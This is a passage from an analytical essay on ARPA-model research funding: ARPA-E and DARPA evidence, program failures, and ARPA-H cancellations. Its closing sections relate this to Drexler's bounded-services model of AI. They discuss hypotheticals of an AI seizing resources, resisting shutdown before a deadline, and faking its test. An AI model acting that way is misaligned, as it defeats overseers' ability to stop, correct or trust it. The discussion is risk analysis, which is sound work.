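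There was no clear difference in business results, which covered venture capital, survival, and whether the start-up had been bought or had sold shares to the public. With 25 companies, though, a real difference could have gone undetected. In the full sample, ARPA-E companies raised venture capital at about 1.05 times the rate of the others. In the matched sample the estimate was 1.9 times, nearly as large as the patent effect, but the plausible range ran from 0.7 to 5.1, so ARPA-E might have slightly hurt these companies' fundraising or multiplied it by five. An earlier report, published in 2017 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that ARPA-E companies raised more than other clean-energy start-ups and were especially likely to be among the top tenth of fundraisers.

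An ARPA-E spokesperson also complained to Physics Today that the 2020 study left out companies that grew out of the agency's university projects, such as QuantumScape. Danielson calculated that these companies, together with some investments the researchers had missed, would nearly double the $984 million of venture capital in the study. Goldstein replied that she had counted only companies that existed when the awards were made, to compare like with like. She was right to do so, because adding later spin-offs to ARPA-E's total and nobody else's would bias the comparison. But her rule does hide an effect if ARPA-E is unusually good at turning university research into companies. Danielson's objection to counting acquisitions is harder to answer. He says a sale usually means that a start-up has given up and sold its technology for less than it cost.

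After adjustment, the rejected applicants raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of start-ups that had never applied. ARPA-E may have turned them down because it recognized they were weak, but it had encouraged these applicants, unlike most of those it rejected. Goldstein and colleagues suggest instead that companies come to ARPA-E with plans that are riskier or need more capital than most, and that an award lets them catch up with the rest of the field. If so, the awards did a lot of good, even though the companies that won them had no advantage over ordinary start-ups.

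The National Academies published their second review of ARPA-E in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), the Academies' announcement of the review, reports that companies that won awards went on to get more patents and more follow-on funding than companies that applied and lost. ARPA-E had already looked good in that comparison in 2020. This comparison doesn't show whether the winners did better than similar companies that never applied.

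The review's totals are large. E&E News reports that ARPA-E's $4.2 billion led to at least 173 new companies, which have raised $15.2 billion from private investors. Grist reports more than $20 billion in additional funding and more than 1,400 patents. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of this would have happened anyway. More than half of the start-ups in ARPA-E's 2010 cohort had found investors before the agency paid them anything.

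The review was not entirely independent, either. ARPA-E paid for it, as Congress had directed. The National Academies (2026) also disclosed that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advised a firm that invests in early-stage clean energy, and the other managed laboratory staff with current ARPA-E funding. The Academies judged that they could not find equally qualified people without such ties. That is believable in a small field, but it also means most people who know ARPA-E well have some reason to favor it.

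### Choosing projects against the reviewers' advice

For most scientists, the practical alternative to a program manager is peer review, in which outside experts score proposals and the funder funds them in order of score. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) distributes most of its research money this way. Critics say that reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas, and several studies support this criticism.

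ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals but lets its program directors ignore the scores, so its files record both what the directors chose and what the reviewers would have chosen. Goldstein and Kearney's 2024 paper uses 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, each scored by about three reviewers on a scale of one to five. In every program, the researchers labeled a funded proposal "promoted" if it would not have been chosen on average score alone. In the program on electric-car batteries, for example, the director funded nine of 74 proposals, so any funded proposal outside the nine with the best average scores was labeled "promoted".

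Directors had promoted 55 percent of the 165 completed projects examined. If they had ignored the reviewers' scores, the figure would have been about 69 percent, so the reviewers had some influence but not much.

When directors departed from the scores, they tended to favor proposals that divided the reviewers over others with the same average. For example, a director would be more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 2, 3.5 and 5 than one with scores of 3, 3.5 and 4, though both average 3.5. A proposal needed a reviewer who strongly supported it, and a low score from another reviewer did little harm. A funder that ranks proposals only by average score cannot give preference to those that divide reviewers.

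Proposals were also more likely to be funded when a reviewer used the word "creative", even after Goldstein and Kearney accounted for the scores. If one reviewer out of three used it, the proposal's chance of funding was about 13 percentage points higher. I wouldn't rely much on this finding alone, since they tested fifteen words and only 2 percent of reviews contained this one.

Promoted projects did about as well as the others. Across all 165 projects, 45 percent had produced a paper, 42 percent a patent application and 32 percent some sign of commercial interest, such as private funding or a new company. Reviewers' opinions of a proposal had no consistent relationship with any of these outcomes. However, projects with one very low score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the reviewer who gave that score may sometimes have been right.

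"About as well" is again imprecise. For patent applications, the data are consistent with promoted projects doing anywhere from 20 points worse to 25 points better. ARPA-E also never funded the high-scoring proposals that directors passed over, so the researchers had no results for them, and they might have done better than the ones chosen instead. And directors presumably overruled reviewers only when they saw something special in a proposal, so equal results don't show that the scores were worthless.

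The study does establish that ARPA-E's directors use their freedom, and that using it did no obvious harm in the short run. It is less certain that they still use it in the same way. The 2026 review found that hiring has shifted toward people late in their careers and from national laboratories, and Lowry reports that the committee wants ARPA-E to adopt performance measures that reward risk-taking.

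### The case for leaving scientists alone

Only the program director has this freedom. The scientist still works to milestones, and there is a serious argument that milestones discourage the kind of research ARPA agencies want.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gives the clearest version of the argument. Someone can use a method they know works fairly well or try a new one that will probably fail but might be much better. Trying the new method is valuable beyond its immediate result because it reveals whether the method is worth using again. Manso asks what kind of reward will get people to try it.

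A made-up example shows how early reviews can discourage scientists from trying new methods. A scientist has three years and can use a familiar method or a new one. The familiar method has a 50 percent chance of giving a useful result each year. The new method has a 30 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, it gives a useful result every year, and if not, it never does. The scientist can find out by trying it for one year, then go back to the familiar method if it fails.

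| Scientist's plan | Average results if funding lasts three years | Average results if funding stops after a failed first year |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar method throughout | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| New method first | 1.6 | 0.9 |

With three secure years, the new method is the better choice. The 30 percent chance of three results contributes 0.9 expected results, and the 70 percent chance of falling back on the familiar method for two years contributes 0.7. A review after the first year removes the fallback, which makes the familiar method the sensible choice even for a scientist who is neither lazy nor timid.

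Manso concludes that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for long-term success. Early success is weak evidence of good work here, because playing safe is the most likely way to get it. He also recommends job security and timely feedback. Laboratory experiments have given the theory some support. People whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more, and more often discovered a new business strategy, than people on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay. The threat of termination could undo the benefit.

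The best-known evidence from working scientists comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a study of biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute, a private organization, backs people rather than projects, tolerates early failure, and lets its investigators change direction. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more closely defined aims. NIH grantees whose records were similar before the Howard Hughes investigators were appointed make a reasonable comparison group, and the investigators went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Their research also moved in new directions. Azoulay explained the logic to MIT News in 2009: "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

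Howard Hughes chooses its investigators very carefully, and its selectors may see promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. Its support is also generous, so money could account for some of the difference. The larger problem is that the comparison is with NIH, which is not an ARPA agency. An NIH grantee usually proposes the project, has to persuade a panel of peers, and deals with a fairly distant funder, whereas an ARPA performer works toward somebody else's target and hears from the manager every month or quarter. The study is good evidence that freedom works better than NIH's constraints, at least for producing influential papers, but it didn't compare freedom with ARPA's constraints.

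Some of the people who know the ARPA model best also sympathize with the case for freedom. Azoulay co-wrote one of the main accounts of the model. Narayanamurti, who found ARPA-E's awards so productive, argues in *Nurturing transformative U.S. energy research* that funders should focus on people rather than projects, because funders who focus on projects are trying to remove the uncertainty that comes with exploring the unknown.

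### Can the manager do the exploring?

One could reply that exploration has to happen somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the performer's laboratory. Goldstein and Kearney contrast ARPA-E with funders that let researchers choose their own direction, and suggest that ARPA-E's program directors are themselves the innovators.

This answers much of Manso's argument. His problem arises because a scientist can quietly return to the familiar method. An ARPA performer has less room to do so, because the manager chose the project for its new method and checks on it regularly. The manager's own terms are close to those Manso recommends. The appointment lasts several years whether or not the projects succeed, and since nobody can make a career at ARPA-E, Goldstein and Kearney see no incentive to build a record of safe choices. Performers also get the timely feedback that Manso recommends.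 They do face a real threat of termination, but at ARPA-E it is milder than in the example, since most teams that miss a milestone keep their funding.

Some evidence suggests that the managers do explore. Nine of the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 worked on energy storage, when storage companies made up only 6 percent of American clean-technology start-ups. Solar panel companies made up a fifth, but ARPA-E funded only one. Most of this pattern is explained by two program directors' decisions to back batteries. EERE's choices looked much more like the industry overall.

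But a manager does most of this exploring before the program starts. Once the call for proposals is out, a team that finds something more interesting than its target has to either persuade the manager to change the plan or leave the discovery for later, while a free scientist can follow it. Far fewer people do the exploring, too. The 1,216 proposals in Goldstein and Kearney's data all responded to 33 programs, so a few dozen people had decided which questions were worth asking.

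The managers also depend on research that somebody else paid for, since many of the ideas they pick up from laboratories and workshops began with scientists. An ARPA agency could therefore get more out of each dollar than a funder that gives scientists more freedom, and still be a poor replacement for it. Goldstein and Kearney warn that this much discretion may not suit an agency without a similar mission.

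### DARPA's loose and strict years

DARPA has tried both approaches. Under Jack Ruina, its director in the early 1960s, office directors and program managers had wide autonomy. They could accept unsolicited proposals and carry unspent money into the next year, according to Azoulay and colleagues. The computing office under J. C. R. Licklider picked strong research groups and gave them broad, long-term support, and the people and ideas behind the ARPANET came largely from that community.

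DARPA became stricter about the research it funded during the Vietnam War, when Congress required military research to have a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. It stayed strict under Heilmeier and loosened in the 1990s. Tony Tether then tightened the milestones again and moved the agency toward military applications. Under him, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half while the total budget held steady.

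The internet came from both freedom and bounded work. Loose funding created the community that knew what to build, but the ARPANET itself was built as a fairly bounded project under an ordinary contract. In 1968 ARPA asked companies to bid on building the network's switching computers to a written specification, and the winner, Bolt Beranek and Newman, delivered the first one in 1969.

The strict years had successes too, including the stealth aircraft under Heilmeier. Under Tether, DARPA ran the desert races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished in 2004, five did in 2005, and several of the people involved later founded the self-driving industry. The races had a clear target, but DARPA offered a prize for reaching it, so it didn't need to supervise the teams or decide when to stop them.

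Too much else changed between these periods for the comparison to isolate the effect of milestones. Computing in the 1960s was a young field with easy discoveries still to make, and few other funders were interested in it. Tether ran DARPA while the country was fighting two wars. The fall in the university share of funding doesn't measure what researchers achieved, and a change of mission could have caused it as easily as the milestones.

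There are also too few big successes to compare. Suppose DARPA starts something as important as the internet once a decade on average, whatever its policy. There would then be a 74 percent chance that no such success began under a director who served three years, and a 45 percent chance under one who served eight. That no other internet began under Heilmeier or Tether is about what one would expect even if their milestones did no harm.

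## Where have ARPA programs failed?

Ranka estimates that at least 90 of every 100 DARPA programs miss their goals or never reach users. Most of these failures are to be expected when attempting difficult things. A smaller number show weaknesses in the ARPA model itself, because nobody enforced a limit, somebody chose a poor target, or the people a program depended on withdrew their support.

### AGILE escaped oversight

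Project AGILE was a secret ARPA program that supported American and allied forces in Vietnam and elsewhere. It began in 1961 at the suggestion of William Godel, the agency's deputy director, and ran for more than a decade. In *DARPA—The Innovation Icon*, Windham and Van Atta describe much of AGILE's work as naive, amateurish and poorly managed. They write that Godel ran the office as his own covert operation, and that ARPA's directors had little access to AGILE and knew little about it.

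The armed forces did take up some of AGILE's work. ARPA tested the AR-15 rifle with South Vietnamese soldiers in 1962, which helped persuade the US military to adopt the version known as the M16. In 1961, ARPA also ran the first trials of spraying herbicides over Vietnam. These trials were a success if judged only by transition to military use, but the military went on to spray millions of gallons of herbicide, including Agent Orange, with terrible effects on people's health.

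Normally, a manager's superiors approve a program's target and can see whether the teams are meeting it. AGILE's secrecy weakened that check, and so did its aim, because no single project could be judged by whether it was "helping to win the war". A court convicted Godel in 1965 over the misuse of government money, but AGILE continued for years without him. Stephen Lukasik, who became director in the early 1970s, considered it an embarrassment and closed it, although he moved parts of it into a new office.

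### Strategic Computing outran the science

In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. Roland and Shiman, in their history of the program, estimate that DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, on top of its usual spending on computing research. DARPA promised three demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

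In the plan, DARPA estimated that navigation software for a vehicle moving at up to 60 kilometers an hour would need about 6,500 rules and would have to apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The software therefore had to become at least 70 times faster, on a computer small enough to fit in the vehicle.

Progress toward these numbers was measurable, but nobody knew whether reaching them would produce a vehicle that could drive. In 1987, the test vehicle crossed about 600 meters of rough ground at 3 kilometers an hour, slower than most people walk. Much of the difficulty was getting the computer to recognize roads and obstacles in camera images when the light changed, which applying rules faster would not have solved. The car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005 averaged about 31 kilometers an hour. It relied on laser sensors and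 software that learned from data, an approach quite different from the 1983 plan's.

The schedule also required advances in chips, parallel computers, vision, speech and reasoning to arrive in time for one another. If a demonstration needs six components, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all six are ready is only about 12 percent. Roland and Shiman conclude that the goal of machine intelligence was a powerful way to organize the research but did not solve the problem of coordinating it.

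The money helped to advance speech recognition and parallel computing, and it trained many researchers. But DARPA did not achieve machine intelligence, and the milestones of individual projects could not show whether that goal was ten years away or fifty. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut its AI funding sharply because he thought other technologies were more promising. The disappointing results gave him some evidence for this, but he was also skeptical of AI in general, and a different manager might have judged the same results more favorably.

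### Programs the public would not accept

DARPA began Total Information Awareness (TIA) in 2002, in response to the September 11 attacks. Its researchers wanted to search very large collections of records, such as travel bookings and payments, for suspicious patterns that could identify terrorists before they struck. As Windham and Van Atta note, the program raised serious questions about privacy. Its leader, the former national security adviser John Poindexter, made matters worse because he had been at the center of the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. He had been convicted, though an appeals court overturned the convictions.

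Better technology would not necessarily have answered the critics. Suppose that a search correctly classifies 99 percent of people, and that 1,000 of 300 million residents are plotting an attack. The search finds 990 plotters but also flags about 3 million innocent people, roughly 3,000 for every plotter. An ordinary citizen could reasonably object to this system even if it met a program manager's demanding target for accuracy.

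Poindexter's office also funded the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. Prices in such markets combine what many people know, and they have often forecast elections well. But the project's website gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, as an example of an event traders might bet on. On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the plan as a market in terrorism and death. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had made a trade, and Poindexter resigned in August.

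Congress cut off funding for TIA that September but allowed intelligence agencies to continue with some of the tools for foreign intelligence. The work that continued became harder for the public to follow.

These two cases point to a gap in Heilmeier's questions. "Who cares?" leads a manager to look for people who would want the result, but not for people who would object to it. ARPA-H later added a question about how people might misperceive or misuse a program. Answering that question well might have saved the Policy Analysis Market, since its designers could have left out assassinations. It is less likely to have saved TIA, because critics objected to the searches themselves.

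### Customers, legislators and contractors can leave

UCAR was a joint program of DARPA and the Army to develop an unmanned armed helicopter that could work alongside piloted aircraft. It began in 2002 with four industrial teams, and DARPA kept two of them for the next phase. In December 2004, the Army withdrew its funding and the program ended before either team had built an aircraft to test.

Blackswift was a proposed hypersonic aircraft that would take off from a runway, reach about six times the speed of sound and land again. Congress gave it only a small part of the money that DARPA and the Air Force had requested for fiscal 2009, and DARPA cancelled it in October 2008.

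Contractors can leave too. In 2017, DARPA chose Boeing to build a reusable spaceplane that was supposed to fly ten times in ten days. Boeing withdrew in January 2020, and the program ended.

In all three cases DARPA had divided the work into phases, but the decisive choice was made by someone whose schedule was unrelated to them. A manager could try to avoid this by securing firm commitments at the start, as Heilmeier did with the Air Force for the stealth aircraft. But a service that pays early may also want a say in the design, and it will usually prefer something close to what it already knows.

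### Results that nobody adopts

A program can meet its target and still change nothing because no one takes the result further. The agency's original purpose makes this more likely in some ways. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary who created ARPA, wanted it to ensure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission" (quoted in Richardson, 2001, *Transitioning DARPA Technology*), but a technology that fits nobody's mission has no obvious buyer.

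Richardson led this study for the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a research institute near Washington. The study compiled 124 past DARPA programs and traced how their products reached the armed services. For products that transitioned in the 1990s, it found three paths:

| Path | Who pays after DARPA | Share of products | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a service's buyers | the service | about 60% | works best when the service has asked for the product |
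| Through industry | a company, which later sells to the service | 30% | greatest average impact, and more mature products |
| Through a service laboratory | the service's research budget | 10% | less average impact than the other two |

These shares leave out the products that never arrived, so they do not show which path is most likely to work. Suppose that 60 products transitioned directly and 30 through industry. If managers had tried the direct path 200 times and the industry path 50 times, the direct path would have worked 30 percent of the time and the industry path 60 percent. Richardson acknowledges that the study documented over 120 successes but did not try to document all the failures, so it could not determine how much any one factor mattered.

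To get around this, the study also followed 18 programs that DARPA started in fiscal 1991. The researchers chose them as a cross-section, without regard to success, and tracked each to see whether it transitioned, was abandoned or remained in development with a transition still possible. This design is much better because it starts with attempts instead of successes. But the sample is very small. If half of the 18 programs had transitioned, the true transition rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

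Richardson judged DARPA's overall record impressive but declined to give a single success rate. He counted the products that transitioned and, where the data allowed, compared that count with the number of programs started. He also assessed the products' quality and considered DARPA's other duties. Richardson conceded that his judgment was somewhat subjective because no objective standard for success existed. DARPA paid for the study, and the DARPA manager who oversaw the contract contributed ideas to it.

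The causes of failure Richardson identified follow largely from DARPA's mission. A solution to a national problem is harder to transition into use than one designed for a single customer, and radical inventions are harder to deliver than modest ones. High turnover among program managers also makes transition harder. The ARPA-E data on changes of director could not have shown this effect, because they did not include whether anyone adopted a result.

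GAO returned to the question in 2015. It could not reliably calculate what share of the 150 programs DARPA completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014 had transitioned to a user, because DARPA defined and tracked transitions inconsistently. This was a serious gap for an agency that was more than 50 years old.

GAO instead examined ten of the programs closely. It found that the two most important factors in a successful transition were demand from the military or a commercial market and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. It also helped if the manager worked actively with potential users and if the program achieved clearly defined technical goals. Ten cases cannot establish how much each factor contributes, but they support Richardson's point that a customer is important. The finding about sustained interest suggests that three to five years is often too short to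 find a user for a technology, and that a later program has to continue the work.

GAO faulted DARPA for putting innovation ahead of transition and giving its managers little training in how to achieve transition. DARPA has since tried to help more directly through its Embedded Entrepreneurship Initiative, which it expanded in 2021. The initiative pays for research teams to hire an experienced business executive who looks for customers and investors. That should help a team with a useful product and no commercial experience, though it can't help if the product has no potential buyers.

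Even adoption may be a poor measure of success. Around the end of the 1990s, DARPA and the Army began Future Combat Systems, a radical attempt to use robotics in ground warfare. Windham and Van Atta describe it as overly ambitious and say the Army rushed it into acquisition. The Army adopted it, and the government spent about $20 billion before the Secretary of Defense cancelled it. Richardson credited DARPA with a transition when a product entered a major development program, because that seemed a promising sign the product would reach the field. By that rule, Future Combat Systems would have counted as a success for years.

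ARPA-H has no armed service to buy what it develops, so it set up one hub to work with patients and health providers and another to work with investors. In fiscal 2025, 18 of its programs, projects and initiatives used the hubs. Skinner reports that the agency told its partners in February 2026 that it was ending its contracts with the two organizations that managed them. It promised to keep offices in Dallas and Boston and to work with its partners more directly. ARPA-H has also stopped measuring how many programs use the hubs, so it will be harder to tell whether programs find more users under the new arrangement than under the old one.

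### HSARPA and the difficulty of copying DARPA

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created HSARPA to do for domestic security what DARPA does for defense. Congress authorized a $500 million fund for its first year. Several people from DARPA joined the new agency, including a former deputy director.

But HSARPA lacked DARPA's independence. It sat inside the department's science directorate, whose head controlled the budget and had pressing needs of his own. After the 2001 attacks, the department wanted detectors and screening equipment that it could install quickly, which left less room for research that might produce results in ten years. The act also reserved at least 10 percent of the fund for work with the Coast Guard through 2005. A later reorganization left HSARPA with only a small share of the directorate's research money.

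The armed services also had laboratories that could develop advanced technology further and a long tradition of buying it. Homeland Security had just combined 22 existing agencies, many with little research experience. HSARPA therefore had weaker control over its money than DARPA and less capable customers. Either would be a handicap, and because HSARPA had both, we can't tell from this case which mattered more. An agency can evidently copy DARPA's name and short programs, and hire some of its staff, without getting the same results.

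### ARPA-H loses its director and several programs

Congress gave ARPA-H more independence than HSARPA, but the agency still answers to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed its first director, Renee Wegrzyn. In Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director removed by Trump administration*, a department spokesperson said that leadership often changes to match an incoming president's priorities, and did not mention her performance.

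In August, the department cancelled about $500 million of funding for mRNA vaccine development, and ARPA-H's chief data officer, Alastair Thomson, resigned over it, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback*. The same month, the government ended several of ARPA-H's own programs. BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head* cites a Politico report, based on eight anonymous sources, that put the lost research funding at around $150 million. That is a tenth of the agency's annual budget. ArentFox Schiff counts three terminated programs, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging, and preventive care.

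The department explained the cancellations by saying that ARPA-H constantly checks whether its programs are "aligned with Administration priorities" and suit its role among other research funders. This is hard to reconcile with the choice of programs. The latest budget request names five priorities for ARPA-H, including health security, trustworthy AI and keeping Americans from becoming patients. Each of the three cancelled programs worked on one of these subjects. The department may have disliked their methods or cost, or thought that somebody else should pay for them, but it did not say so.

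By November 2025 ARPA-H had a new permanent director, Alicia Jackson, a former deputy director of DARPA's biology office. The layoffs in February 2026 came the same week the agency received its full budget for the year. The agency was changing direction more than it was shrinking, and it kept starting new work. Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2026), a list kept by a group that lobbies for health research, shows 16 programs and other initiatives launched between late September 2025 and early June 2026, or about two a month.

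Its budget has also been steadier than the arguments about it, as the figures in ARPA-H's budget request show:

| Fiscal year | President's request | House proposal | Senate proposal | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.5 billion | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $5 billion | $2.75 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
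| 2025 | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | $945 million | $945 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

President Biden first asked for several times what Congress would give, and President Trump has asked for much less. Congress has kept the agency's budget at $1.5 billion for four years, but a manager planning a five-year program in 2024 had to take seriously the possibility that the agency would lose two-thirds of its money.

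An appropriation no longer guarantees funding either. In September 2026 the White House cancelled $810 million that Congress had approved for health, education and other programs, according to Roll Call's *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress* (2026). A president can ask Congress to cancel funding and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If the fiscal year ends first, the money can lapse without a vote. Leading appropriators in both parties called the move illegal, but the Supreme Court had ruled for the administration in a case about a similar cancellation of foreign aid.

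The cancelled money included $28 million for health research, which Roll Call does not link to ARPA-H. The agency's funds are still at risk, because the method used can cancel money that has not yet been committed. ARPA-H missed its own target for committing funds by a wide margin in fiscal 2025, and the longer it takes to commit them, the more could be cancelled.

### Was UPGRADE the cancelled cybersecurity program?

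UPGRADE is an ARPA-H program to help hospitals find and fix security flaws in medical devices. It matches the description of the cybersecurity program that the government reportedly cancelled in August 2025. But on 20 November 2025, ARPA-H announced ten teams for UPGRADE and an initial commitment of up to $43 million (*UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*). Jackson praised the program in the announcement.

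Later evidence also suggests that, whatever happened in August, the government did not end UPGRADE for good. ARPA-H's *Programs* lists UPGRADE. The list seems to date from January 2026, since it includes a program launched on 13 January but not one launched on 30 January. The budget request published in April credits UPGRADE with helping to develop automated defenses for hospitals.

The discrepancy has a few possible explanations. Officials may have cancelled UPGRADE and then changed their minds, perhaps after the cancellation became public or a new director arrived. They may have ended a different cybersecurity effort, although the obvious candidate, an earlier ARPA-H initiative on hospital security called DIGIHEALS, appears on the same list, and the agency was planning further demonstrations for 2026. Or Politico's sources may have described a decision that the department never carried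 out.

A reversal seems the most likely of these, though there is little evidence for it. ARPA-H first announced UPGRADE on 20 May 2024, exactly 18 months before it named the teams. An interruption would help explain the wait, but so would slow contracting, a general problem at the agency. Research!America's list for June 2026 does not include UPGRADE among the active programs, which could be an oversight or reflect a later change.

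The other two terminations are easier to identify. Research!America lists INDEX, a marketplace for medical images for training AI, as cancelled. The preventive-care program was probably HEROES, which began in January 2024. It appears in Research!America's *ARPA-H Initiatives at a Glance* (2024) but in neither of the 2026 lists.

### Stopping on evidence and stopping for other reasons

An agency stops a project on evidence when a result shows that the team is unlikely to reach the target, or that reaching it is no longer worth the cost. DARPA did this in 2015 with ALASA, a program to launch small satellites from a fighter jet for less than $1 million each. The design depended on a new propellant, and DARPA called off the launches after it exploded in two ground tests. Anyone who proposes a similar rocket now knows to solve the propellant problem first.

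ARPA-H launched INDEX on 25 November 2024, and the government reportedly ended it the following August. DARPA takes about that long to get from a call for proposals to signed contracts, so INDEX can hardly have produced enough results to fail a serious technical test. Its cancellation is almost no evidence of whether the marketplace would have worked. The same is true of Blackswift and the Policy Analysis Market, and someone could sensibly propose either idea again.

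Jackson assured Congress that ARPA-H quickly ends projects that miss their milestones, and this may well be true of individual projects. But missed milestones were not the official reason for the best-known terminations in the agency's short history, which took place before she arrived. Those terminations show that the government can stop ARPA-H's work quickly, but not that it stops the right work.

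The reasons for ending a program can be hard to separate. Most difficult projects miss some target, so an official who wants to end one for political reasons can often cite a technical reason instead. Almost any of ARPA-E's red ratings, for example, could have served as a respectable excuse. Conversely, a manager who has lost faith in a technology may find it kinder to blame the budget.

Elected officials have to be able to stop research that works when they decide that the country shouldn't do it or that the money would do more good elsewhere. If TIA's searches had worked perfectly, a purely technical review would have let the program continue, and the public would have objected just as strongly. Officials may decide badly, as they may have done with INDEX, but milestones can't replace their judgment.

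An agency can record why it stops a project. If the project failed technically, the agency could publish the milestone, the result and the name of the official who judged the result inadequate. If priorities changed, it could name the new priority and state how the project was performing at the time. Researchers could then count the two kinds of cancellation separately, and a later manager would know whether an idea was abandoned because it failed or because priorities changed.

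## Does the record show that ambitious research needs no open-ended agent?

The history of the ARPA agencies suggests an argument against the view that ambitious research needs a person or system that pursues its aim without limit:

1. ARPA agencies have produced ambitious results.
2. They did so through units of work that were each bounded.
3. Those units succeeded without anyone pursuing the aim without limit.
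4. Therefore, people can do ambitious research without an open-ended agent.

Here an open-ended agent is a person or system that pursues an aim with no finishing point, chooses its own next step, and carries on unless somebody manages to stop it. One clear case of ambitious research succeeding without such an agent would prove that none is needed, even though most DARPA programs fail and freer funding may often do better. A case doesn't count if an open-ended agent did essential work in the background.

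### Ambitious results from limited work

DARPA's stealth aircraft and the ARPANET show that ARPA agencies can produce ambitious results. Bounded work's share of the credit is less certain. Azoulay and colleagues classify research funders by who comes up with the ideas and who controls the project. At an ARPA agency, the funder sets the problem and stays closely involved. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both the ideas and the control to the scientist, while the Gates Foundation sets the problem and then lets researchers explore it. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that ARPA agencies complement other funders but cannot replace them.

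Most of the work was bounded, though some of the limits were loose. The ARPANET is a mixed case, since it also depended on looser funding. The stealth aircraft, from the strict Heilmeier years, is a clearer example of bounded work. ARPA-E often extended its projects, but they still ended, so they count as bounded even if a deadline moved by six months.

It is much harder to show that the programs could have succeeded without anyone pursuing the aim in an open-ended way. Critics of a similar proposal for AI have raised most of the relevant objections.

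### Drexler's version of the argument

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that even extremely capable AI could take the form of many services instead of one agent with its own goals. He defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation system might need extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job is over when it has translated the text.

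Drexler applies the idea to cancer research, which he argues could advance without any AI system having the goal of curing cancer. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had imagined that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments, because nothing in the goal rules these out. Drexler replies that nobody needs to assign cancer research as a single task. In practice it consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modeling cells and comparing proposals. Separate AI systems could do these jobs, and one that runs experiments would work in a particular laboratory on a fixed budget. Patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures would keep the powers they have now.

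In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this arrangement to human institutions, in which planning teams propose options, decision-makers choose among them, and other units carry out limited tasks while monitors look for problems. He points out that people reached the Moon this way, although no single person understood the whole project. This is close to the argument based on the ARPA agencies.

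Drexler goes too far when he claims that bounded tasks don't give rise to goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Suppose an AI agent succeeds only if its knee implant carries a certain load at month 18. The agent fails if somebody switches it off at month 12, so until the deadline it has much the same reason to resist being switched off as an agent with no deadline. It could also benefit from taking extra money or faking the test. The deadline only reduces this problem, by removing any reason to keep going after month 18 or to save resources for later.

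### Do people supply the missing drive?

People in ARPA programs usually have aims beyond what their agreements require. A professor who joins NITRO may have studied cartilage for twenty years and plan to study it for twenty more. The program funds five years of that work. She brings ideas from earlier grants, and she will look for another sponsor when the money stops. Managers have long-term aims too. Bounded programs may work only because ambitious people carry the research from one program to the next.

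The National Academies illustrate the value of this kind of persistence with a story about Thomas Edison. After he had run more than 9,000 failed experiments on a nickel-iron battery, a friend told him it was a shame to have wasted so much effort. Edison answered that he now knew several thousand things that wouldn't work. He eventually sold a nickel-iron battery, but few go/no-go reviews would have let him continue long enough to do so.

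One reply is that what people care about is distinct from what they are allowed to do. Drexler observes that institutions direct work through authority, delegation and review, without having to control anyone's aspirations. When the cartilage researcher loses her funding, she writes another application rather than taking over the laboratory. Her budget and authority remain limited even if her ambition lasts all her life.

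A funder can also buy some persistence. It could pay a testing laboratory a fixed price to try 9,000 battery materials, and the laboratory's staff wouldn't need to care about batteries. But after 5,000 failures, somebody would have to decide that the remaining 4,000 tests were worth paying for, and that person would probably care about the result.

Nearly every ARPA team had people with lasting ambitions, so we can't tell how the programs would have gone without those ambitions. To find out, an agency would have to compare committed teams with equally skilled teams that had no interest in the subject beyond the contract. We can tell that researchers didn't need unlimited money or authority to get ambitious results, though they may well have needed lasting ambition.

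### Where does the exploring happen?

Azoulay and colleagues place most of an ARPA agency's exploration in the program manager's choice of problems and projects. Some also happens above and below the manager:

| Who explores | What they look for | What can end the search |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and office directors | broad challenges worth several programs | Congress, the administration or the end of their term |
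| Program manager | a problem to attack and teams to fund | rejection by the director or the end of the manager's term |
| Performer | a way to reach the target | a no-go decision or the end of the agreement |
| Scientists with freer funding | whatever seems promising to them | loss of funding or interest |

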